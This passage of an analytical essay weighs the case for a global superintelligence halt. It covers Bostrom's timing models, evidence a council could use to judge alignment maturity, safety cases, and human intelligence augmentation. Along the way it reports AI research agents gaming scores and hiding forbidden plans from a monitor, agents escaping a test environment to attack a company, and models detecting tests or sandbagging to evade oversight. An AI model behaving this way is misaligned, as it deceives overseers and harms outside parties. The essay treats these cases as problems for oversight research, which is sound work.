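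Some governments might have reasons to keep the halt in place. One that was behind in AI when the halt began might not want its rivals to start advancing again. Another might face voters who had come to depend on the halt to protect their jobs. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a mass political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. This is awkward for MIRI, which has made public communication a priority, because a successful campaign may create voters who later refuse to let the halt end. Bostrom also points out that under tight global enforcement, AI development couldn't continue anywhere, so no foreign success would put pressure on the Council to reconsider.

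A veto might not preserve the halt forever. If one government kept refusing to lift it despite strong evidence for doing so, the other would have a reason to withdraw. A government that valued the halt would therefore have to weigh each refusal against the risk of losing the whole agreement.

The other reason is that the same veto can block tighter limits. If some research evaded the restrictions, training methods would keep improving. A deadlocked Council couldn't tighten the limits in response, so the halt would weaken even though the ban remained in force.

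Cheaper hardware would also make the halt harder to enforce. The price of computation has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945. If a ban made chips ten times as expensive, continued progress at that rate could cancel the increase within about a decade. Critics conclude that a halt lasting more than a few decades would need something close to a global police state, and that people who grew up under one might come to see technological standstill as normal. Governments would be more likely to abandon the halt than to accept that much surveillance. For the halt to become permanent, the United States and China would have to cooperate closely enough to keep tightening it for generations, yet never agree to end it. That could happen if both preferred the world as it was, but the veto doesn't imply that they would, so critics have to argue for it separately.

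### What would a permanent ban cost?

In his paper, Bostrom tries to calculate how the timing of superintelligence affects people who are already alive, leaving out future generations. He compares humanity, which loses about 170,000 people a day, to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

His simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, so the second option is a permanent ban. He takes the average remaining life expectancy today to be 40 years. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when

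(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Launching superintelligence would give people a longer life expectancy than a permanent ban at any risk below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, people could expect 700 more years on average with a launch, and 40 under a permanent ban. The 97 per cent threshold depends mostly on the assumption that people could expect 1,400 more years after a successful launch. If they could expect only 60, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the break-even risk at 33 per cent.

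Of course, people could also wait and launch later. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the present rate. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and *r* measures the speed of safety progress. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch comes at a risk of about 19 per cent. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to get there. From 50 per cent it takes 9.4 years, and from 80 per cent it takes 13.8.

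Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, so that years of life count for less the further off they are. Because most of those 1,400 years are very far off, the same discount lowers the break-even risk in the simple comparison from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. He also tries making life after a successful launch twice as good as life now, which favours an earlier launch, and giving each extra year of life a little less value than the one before, which usually favours a later one. The table shows the best delay in each model when the starting risk is 50 per cent.

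| Risk removed each year | Basic model | With 3% discount | Discount, and life twice as good | Same, with extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
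| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Most of these delays are much shorter than the decades-long halt MIRI wants governments to prepare for. But MIRI is more pessimistic than the table's assumptions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 92.9 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent, safety progress of 1 per cent a year and the 3 per cent discount. Someone who shares MIRI's view of alignment could therefore accept Bostrom's method and still support a very long halt.

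The same arithmetic helps answer the complaint that MIRI's standard is too high. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The risk would fall to 10 per cent in about 15 years, 1 per cent in 37 years and 0.1 per cent in 59 years, so a strict standard would lengthen the halt without making it permanent. But if progress slowed to 2 per cent a year, reaching 1 per cent would take about 194 years, which is effectively a permanent ban for everyone now alive. Bostrom's decision-maker, who launches at 19 per cent, accepts almost twice the risk that Scher and colleagues think would justify stopping, so even with perfect information the Council's members could disagree about whether to end the halt.

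### Why Bostrom prefers a short, late pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers could then test that system and use its abilities in their work. In his examples, they remove 70 per cent of the risk a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for a year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. Once the fast progress ends, waiting longer usually does more harm than good. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years in four of his eight examples, about a year or less in three, and 4.1 years in the other.

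This leads Bostrom to the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should move quickly until the system exists, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. MIRI's halt would instead stop development early and hold it there. MIRI answers that the late stage is also when a mistake could be fatal. The quick gains depend on people being able to experiment on a nearly finished superintelligence without losing control of it, and the two sides disagree about whether they could.

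In another version of the model, developers don't know the risk but can run safety tests as their research advances. The best plan then has no fixed launch date, and developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The modelled tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, which the Council could ignore under MIRI's draft.

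### Does the calculation leave out what matters?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's model doesn't reflect what people want. He expects that most people would think the question mad if they were offered a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A halt that ended only with such a majority would have an exit condition that is not on MIRI's list and that opinion polls could measure.

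Averaging life expectancy also hides who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. By his simple comparison, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people would then be worthwhile so long as the remaining 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years, which very few people would accept.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that delay causes deaths, because he expects a rushed superintelligence to kill the same people. He recommends faster biomedical research, with help from narrow AI, and preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime so that later medicine might revive them. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so preservation is unlikely to work. The case for faster research is stronger, and Bostrom's own reasoning supports it. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90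 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

Whether a long halt is much better than a permanent ban depends most on how much future generations count. For people alive today, a halt of several decades is not much better than a ban, since half of them would be dead after 28 years at the death rate Bostrom uses. The same delay hardly matters to people who would be born centuries from now, while extinction would mean that they never lived. In 2003 Bostrom argued that, if future people count fully, a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by a single percentage point. Governments rarely give future people this much weight, and most spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing harm to distant generations.

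Counting future people makes a long halt much easier to defend, but it also means that a permanent one would be a very great loss. Suppose, as a simplification, that a future without superintelligence is worth nothing compared with one in which it goes well. Someone who thinks racing ahead has a 95 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that a halt which eventually ended would reduce this to 10 per cent, should support the halt even if it has a 94 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Someone who thinks the danger is 10 per cent, and that a halt would reduce it to 1 per cent, should oppose the halt if its chance of becoming permanent is above about 9 per cent. MIRI's estimate of the danger is therefore high enough to justify a halt with vague exit conditions, but MIRI can't expect governments with lower estimates to accept one.

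## How could anyone tell that alignment science is mature enough?

Nobody has a test that would show whether alignment science is ready for superintelligence. A council could still check whether alignment researchers can do what researchers in a mature science usually can: predict results before seeing them, fix problems in ways that outsiders can confirm, explain how their systems work, and defend their conclusions against people trying to refute them. But researchers could demonstrate these abilities only on systems weaker than the one the council had to decide about.

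### Predictions made in advance

Researchers who understand a system should be able to predict roughly how it will behave in situations they have not tried. A council could ask a team to file its predictions before training a model, then have a separate group run the experiments. The most useful predictions would be specific and surprising, for example that a certain training method will make a model more honest with its users but no more honest with anyone else. Correctly predicting that next year's model will share most of this year's faults would be weak evidence of understanding.

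Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, suggest training an AI forecaster for a similar purpose. It would predict the failures of each new generation of models from how developers trained it and how earlier generations failed. The forecaster could learn from past generations, whose outcomes are already known. During a halt, there would be no new frontier models to predict, but a council could test human researchers in the same way by asking a team that had studied only older models to predict the failures of newer ones. It might struggle to find experts who hadn't already read about those failures.

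A good record of predictions could be luck. If 100 teams each made five predictions at even odds, about three teams would get all five right by chance, and those are the teams everyone would hear about. The council would therefore have to register every team's predictions in advance. A team that is good at predicting the small step from one generation to the next might also be wrong about a large one.

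### Fixes that outsiders can confirm

MIRI wants a years-long record of solved alignment problems. Some of the best evidence from 2026 that researchers can build one comes from a study by Chen and colleagues, largely the work of Anthropic. They studied ten familiar failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, they had five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for a training method that would reduce it.

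Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours and could read what the other four agents had found. An AI monitor examined the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

The score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. A method that raised a model from 40 to 70 per cent on a benchmark would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks for each failure using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. Closing 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks gives 43 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 50, and a method that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero. They also disqualified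 methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the failures in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

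28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it probably includes some luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Experienced researchers seem to be poor at guessing which methods will work, but they can find out within an hour by running an experiment.

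Results like these would be stronger evidence if other laboratories repeated them on models and tests they chose themselves. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other laboratories can try. Even then, a council could be misled, because a method can raise a test score without fixing the underlying fault. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A council would therefore need several different kinds of test and would have to keep some of them secret.

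Automated researchers can also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became one of the study's reported methods, but the count covers only the cheating the monitors caught. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research and much of the checking, including approving the agents' code and confirming suspected cheating, so it might have the same blind spots in both roles.

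The most serious limitation is that people can only build benchmarks for failures they know about. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures first appear in the most capable models, while others seem too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that summer. During limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's response was a sensible way to learn from mistakes that people can survive: it suspended access, built new tests from what it had learned, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

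### Understanding what happens inside a model

Tests of behaviour show how a model acted but not why. To learn why, researchers would have to understand the model's internal workings. Scher and colleagues write that, at present, researchers can sometimes find internal features that correspond to particular inputs and switch them on, but most of the mechanism remains opaque. Partial knowledge can still be useful. For example, to resist jailbreaks, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study combined safety training with direct edits to an internal pattern that governs whether a model refuses a request.

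A council could test this kind of understanding with a blind exercise. One team would secretly train some models to pursue a hidden goal and leave others unchanged. A second team would examine the models' internals and report which had a hidden goal and what it was. Including unchanged models would expose investigators who reported hidden goals where there were none. If several teams kept succeeding with larger models and subtler goals, the council would have good reason to believe that the teams' tools worked on models of that kind.

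Even if the tools could find goals that researchers had planted in a model, there would be less reason to believe that they worked on goals nobody had planted. A goal that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be much more entangled with the rest of the model. An explanation could also account for 99 per cent of a model's behaviour and miss the part that matters, because a mechanism that became active only when the model could escape human control would have almost no effect on its everyday behaviour.

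Developers could make the problem worse by training a model until their tools found nothing wrong, because the training might make a bad goal undetectable to those tools instead of removing it. A council should therefore insist that developers keep some inspection tools out of training and use them only for the final examination.

### Safety cases and hostile reviewers

A safety case would bring the other evidence together. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but each one applies to a system only in a given context. Engineers can specify that context for a reactor, including where it will stand and what it will do, but nobody could list the situations in which a superintelligence might act.

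Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments for an advanced AI system into four types:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Its developers' control measures would prevent one.
- The system could cause a catastrophe but people can trust it not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge it safe, and people can rely on their judgment.

Developers can use the first two arguments for today's models, but a superintelligence would undermine both. The draft agreement defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, so no one could argue that it lacked that ability. Control would be very difficult to maintain over a system much smarter than its guards, and it has already failed with weaker systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case for superintelligence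 would therefore have to rest almost entirely on trust, either in the system itself or in AI advisers that people had somehow shown to be trustworthy. A developer could have a long history of successful safety cases and still have little practice making one that depends on trust.

Anthropic explored part of the problem in 2024 by sketching safety cases for a hypothetical model that might deliberately underperform on tests and undermine monitoring. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities would not show that such a model lacks them.

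In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

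OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies heavily on security and isolation during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The proposal may make training runs safer, but as evidence about superintelligence it mainly shows that a leading developer did not consider alignment mature at the time.

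In OpenAI's scheme, the reviewers are the company's own managers. A council deciding whether to end a halt would want reviewers who gained from finding flaws, perhaps through a large cash prize, and who had full access to the model and its training data. It could also measure their skill by planting errors in the safety case. If the reviewers found 18 of 20 planted errors, the council might estimate that they had found about 90 per cent of the real ones. That estimate would be too high if the real errors were harder to find, and they probably would be, because the people who wrote the case had missed them.

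### Why success on weaker systems may not carry over

All this evidence would come from systems that people could study and correct. The decisive test would be to build a superintelligence, give it a real opportunity to take control, and see whether it did, but nobody could run that test safely. A sufficiently bad alignment failure might leave nobody able to try again, whereas a failed attempt to make AI more capable just leaves developers with a disappointing model.

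Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that the leading companies' alignment plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models pass human ability, and all the available data comes from before that point.

Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had been trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and was fairly good at it. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism when answering questions but wrote racist poems. What it had learned in one domain did not carry over to the other. The developers had to change its training, which they could do because the failure was obvious and harmless to fix.

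Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view when he and Irving argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Irving recalls that Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise if developers trained a model on plenty of it and then scaled the model up. Irving accepts that better models generalise better, but thinks developers are relying on this too much.

Part of a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues bears on this disagreement because it used a weaker model to help align a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score in Petri audits to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.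 The result is encouraging, but the two models are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The early version had also received some alignment training, and the audits covered only the ten failures under study.

People who favour continued experiments reply that developers could approach superintelligence gradually instead of jumping to it from today's models. They could make each system slightly more capable than the last, study it under tight controls, correct its faults, and use it to help align the next. Dangerous tendencies would probably appear first in mild form, while people could still recover. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained smaller models to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according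 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

Small steps would make each experiment more informative, but the risks accumulate. Suppose it took 20 steps to reach superintelligence, and alignment had a 99 per cent chance of carrying over at each one. The chance of it carrying over every time would be about 82 per cent, or about 36 per cent if the chance at each step were 95 per cent. These figures assume that nobody catches a failure between steps. The experimenters expect to catch most failures, whereas MIRI worries that a capable enough system would hide them until nobody could correct it. Measuring how well people detect misalignment as models approach human ability could settle much of the disagreement, but the two sides also disagree about whether anyone should build the models needed to do that.

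Theory may offer some help without such models. Irving co-founded Resolution, a research nonprofit that plans to use mathematics and scaled-down experiments to imitate the problems of supervising something smarter than oneself. He doesn't expect a complete proof of safety. A theorem showing that one family of training methods fails under certain conditions would still be valuable, and other mathematicians could check it. It would be harder for them to check whether a real AI system met the theorem's assumptions, so a council could have a correct proof that doesn't apply to the system it is judging.

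### When a model recognises the test

Even for existing models, a clean test record does not rule out serious failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a serious failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in every million decisions.

That calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Models can sometimes detect tests because the situations are artificial or too neatly designed to invite misbehaviour. A misaligned model that detected a test could behave well until the test ended.

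The strength of a clean test record as evidence of alignment depends less on the number of tests than on how often a model that is only pretending to be aligned would fail to recognise them. Suppose a council thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or pretending. If a pretender would recognise every test, both kinds of model would always pass, and the council should still put the chance of pretence at 50 per cent after a million tests. If a pretender would fail to recognise one test in ten and misbehave, it would have only a 12 per cent chance of passing all 20 tests in a set of 20, and a clean record would reduce the probability of pretence to about 11 per cent.

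Researchers can estimate how well a model recognises tests by asking it to sort test conversations from real ones, but a deceptive model could deliberately answer wrongly. In their work with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training that made a model more aware of evaluations. This prevents a method from scoring better by increasing that awareness, but it does not reduce the awareness the model already had. They recommend developing realistic tests that are difficult for models to recognise.

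Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test or intends to cheat. OpenAI now measures how reliably its monitors detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before release. Reading the reasoning works as long as it is honest and people can follow it, and neither is certain with a superintelligence.

### Could present institutions judge the work?

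Yudkowsky has written that he no longer believes present civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it and its academic bureaucracy cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, MIRI's conditions would be unreliable, because the same institutions would certify the record of solved problems and supply the experts for the consensus. He proposes making people more intelligent first.

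Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, pointed out that if institutions can't judge alignment work, then policymakers can't tell that Yudkowsky is right about how hard alignment is. Wei Dai worried that alignment might seem to make progress over the next few years, whether the progress was real or an illusion that most people couldn't see through. MIRI would then lose credibility, and policymakers might stop listening to its other reasons for caution.

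During a halt, a council would risk making the same mistake. A series of individually sound results like those of Chen and colleagues could persuade governments that researchers had nearly solved alignment when they had solved only the measurable part. Businesses that wanted to resume development would publicise every success. Yudkowsky might call the results irrelevant, but the council would have no obvious way to tell whether he understood the problem better than everyone else or had simply made up his mind.

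A member of MIRI's staff told Wei Dai that policymakers don't have to judge the hardest question. They can see that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leading researchers think there is a serious chance of failing to solve it in time. The staff member also thought MIRI should acknowledge any major progress and treat it as a reason to be less confident about a shutdown. This is a good answer about whether to begin a halt, but it helps much less with deciding when to end one, because people can recognise an unsolved problem more easily than they can confirm a solution.

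Others are more hopeful about the science itself. Soares describes alignment as a fairly normal problem of mastering a scientific field. He is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts, and because he doesn't expect most people to see the need until it is too late. He also thinks people would have little time to study general AI systems before those systems killed them, but he would still have hope if that were the only problem. One researcher, who thinks alignment might be solvable within ten years, guesses that only 10 to 20 people have ever developed original approaches to it and that many of them share a background.

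That researcher compares the field to physics before special relativity. Late-nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the right ideas but would not give up the notion of absolute rest. A council could learn from this that independent groups can confirm each other's work for decades while sharing a false assumption, and that a breakthrough may come from someone with no long record of success. However, physicists did come to accept Einstein's theory, largely because it made predictions that other people could test.

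Yudkowsky's claim therefore seems too strong for the parts of alignment where experiments give quick, clear answers, but more plausible for the rest. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because benchmarks could measure success, and they contrast them with problems such as supervising a system on tasks that people cannot evaluate. They also cite an argument that automated research on such problems could be dangerous, because flawed human judgment would let errors through. A superintelligence would do many things that people couldn't evaluate, so a council would have to rely on institutions for the judgments they are worst at making.

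Governments could start measuring that weakness now by giving reviewers a mixture of sound alignment results and results with serious but well-hidden flaws, and seeing how often the reviewers told them apart. If experts did no better than chance, their consensus would be a poor exit condition. If they did well, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, but only for the kinds of flaw that someone had known how to insert.

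### What researchers could do during a halt

Articles IV and VIII of the draft agreement contain no general exemption for alignment research, but they would allow much of it. The rules for each project would depend largely on how much computation it needed.

| Work | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Running or examining existing models | No approval for ordinary use, though clusters above 16 H100s operate under monitoring |
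| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, or an existing one with 10^22 to 10^23 | Disclosure of all code and data, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | A special exemption from the CTB, which either government can veto |

The small-model experiments of Chen and colleagues would fit within these limits. Each run took 30 minutes on an Nvidia H200, which performs about 10^15 operations a second, so it used at most about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Even if inspectors counted 1,601 such runs as one, the total would be about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the level at which monitoring begins. Irving's theoretical work might need even less computation.

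Larger experiments would be harder. Above 10^22 FLOP, researchers could use only techniques on the CTB's whitelist. Much alignment research consists of inventing new training techniques, which wouldn't be on the list until the CTB added them. American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse consent for a run or demand changes to it.

The research restrictions in Article VIII apply at every scale and cover training methods that would significantly increase general capabilities. Alignment methods sometimes do this. Training models on human ratings, which researchers developed partly for safety, also made chatbots far more useful. Researchers who were unsure about a project could ask the CTB's Research Controls division, which would class restricted work as either controlled or banned. Controlled work could continue under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work, so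 independent groups would be unable to confirm that a banned alignment method worked.

The 2026 results also raise a problem that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid. They wrote their draft in 2025, when they thought existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how people run them as well as how they train them. Agents that can search for better alignment methods could search for ways to make models more capable in much the same way. A halt that began now might therefore have to restrict, or at least closely monitor, the automated researchers that could help to end it.

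Critics of the restrictions have a stronger case about failures that appear only in advanced systems. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will emerge only when agents work for days at a time, and that studying them will take many long training runs. OpenAI found its new failures by using a more persistent model. If such failures are common, researchers with only older models would be preparing for the wrong problems. MIRI would answer that whatever makes the advanced systems informative also makes them dangerous.

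Supporters of the halt say that researchers could apply for exceptions, and the draft treaty partly supports this. Under Article IV, the CTB may exempt specific activities, including safety evaluations and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP without raising the ceiling for everyone, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. But the CTB does not have to grant exemptions, and Article IV sets no deadline for deciding on them. When OpenAI paused many of its projects in August 2026 to improve security, it moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure systems first. Negotiators could write a similar priority into the treaty.

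If the restrictions cut the pace of research to a fifth, a 20-year halt would produce as much progress as four years of unrestricted research. That would still be a gain if Irving is right that superintelligence could otherwise arrive in two to three years. But if alignment depends on experiments that the Council refuses to allow, extending the halt would not help.

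## Could human intelligence augmentation provide the way out?

Human intelligence augmentation might help people solve alignment, but probably not in the first few decades of a halt. Parents can already use only one of the main methods, embryo selection, which might add 4 to 7 IQ points. The methods that might add 50 points do not yet work in humans, and children born using them would need 20 to 30 years to become researchers.

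### Why MIRI wants abler people

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can solve alignment in principle, but not at their present level of ability. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that today's researchers' belief that they have a solution is poor evidence that they do. They compare these researchers to alchemists who wrongly thought they knew how to turn lead into gold. Alchemists could be wrong for centuries without endangering many other people, but one wrong theory of alignment could kill everyone.

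People with augmented intelligence might solve the alignment problem. Einstein worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before anyone saw its effects on satellite clocks. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnology researchers on the book's website, suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might do something similar for alignment. They might also know when they had failed. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine researchers who notice their own rationalising and no longer expect a clever idea to work when it won't.

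Ending a halt depends at least as much on recognising false alignment solutions as on finding a true one. Yudkowsky believes present institutions can't judge alignment work. If he is right, a correct solution could go unnoticed among many wrong ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer augmenting human intelligence to handing the alignment problem to AI because humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people have much the same basic motives as everyone else, and others have some chance of telling which of them are kind. Smarter people could also help without solving alignment, perhaps by designing better treaties or by speeding up medicine enough to weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence.

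By the start of 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares thought that humanity should pursue cognitive enhancement first and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Their colleagues at MIRI were hopeful about this to varying degrees, and one wanted to keep a substantial focus on technical research. Wei Dai had been recommending augmentation since 2011, when he thought MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly. He now suspects it is overconfident about how hard alignment is.

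MIRI has never made augmentation a formal requirement. Barnett and Scher list it, along with whole-brain emulation, among the questions to study during a long moratorium, and it does not appear in any of the four possible conditions in the 2025 report. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" and want governments to invest in several other approaches that don't depend on AI. They add that people who dislike augmentation can still support a halt.

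*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* argues firmly that the halt has to come first. It compares augmented humans racing against AI to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. The enhanced researchers would have to grow up, and would then need years or decades to work on alignment.

### How much abler they would need to be

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on augmentation, aims for many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale (mean 100, standard deviation 15). He estimates that one in a trillion people would naturally reach this level, so probably nobody alive has. He advises against going further because each additional change to how people develop brings more risk.

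A score of 205 means little as a test result, because there is no population of such people to calibrate a test against. The target makes more sense as "far beyond anyone now living". Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) defines strong amplification more modestly, as a gain of 30 to 50 points. That would make an average person a genius, or a genius one of the best in the world.

Nobody knows whether either gain would be enough. Governments could get some early evidence by testing reviewers on alignment research with planted flaws. If the most intelligent reviewers found many more flaws than the others, that would be some reason to expect even more intelligent people to do better still. If experience or temperament mattered more, the case for augmentation would be weaker.

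### Embryo selection

Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can ask a laboratory to sequence DNA from several embryos, then choose to implant the one with the highest polygenic score for intelligence. This score combines many thousands of genetic variants with small effects, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with test results in large samples.

Suppose a score explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ. Embryos from the same parents vary about half as much in their scores as unrelated people do, so their predicted IQs have a standard deviation of

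15 × √(0.10 / 2) ≈ 3.4 points.

The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an expected gain of about 5 points over an embryo chosen at random.

The 10 per cent figure can be misleading, because scores also reflect differences between families. Parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide a richer home, so a score's accuracy among unrelated people can reflect both. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so only the direct effect of the DNA helps in choosing between them.

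Researchers estimate that effect by comparing siblings, whose genetic differences come from the "Mendelian lottery" (King's College London, *What do polygenic scores really predict*). *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities and educational traits* covered 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales, aged 7 to 26. About half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families. In *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development*, the association between a cognitive score and school achievement was more than a third weaker within families.

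*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* reports one of the best results for publicly available scores. Its combined score explained 12 per cent of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25 among unrelated people, a correlation of about 0.35. If the correlation were a third lower within families, it would be about 0.23, and the 10 per cent in the formula would become 5.

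Researchers at a company that sells a score report a much higher figure. Using 4,642 sibling pairs from Britain and 736 from the United States, they estimated that the score has a within-family correlation of about 0.45 with underlying ability, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. This is equivalent to explaining about 20 per cent of the variance. The company withheld the details of its algorithm, so nobody else can verify how well the score predicts, and one of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason.

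| Estimate | Variance used in the formula | Standard deviation between siblings | Expected gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 10% | 3.4 points | 5.2 points |
| Public score, reduced by a third | 5% | 2.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Commercial score, British test results | 13% | 3.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Commercial score, corrected for test error | 20% | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

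Even the sibling estimates are uncertain. *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* (Fletcher, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with family data and simulations and found that it generally fails to recover direct genetic effects. In practice, many couples also don't get ten viable embryos from a round of IVF, and the best one may not lead to a birth.

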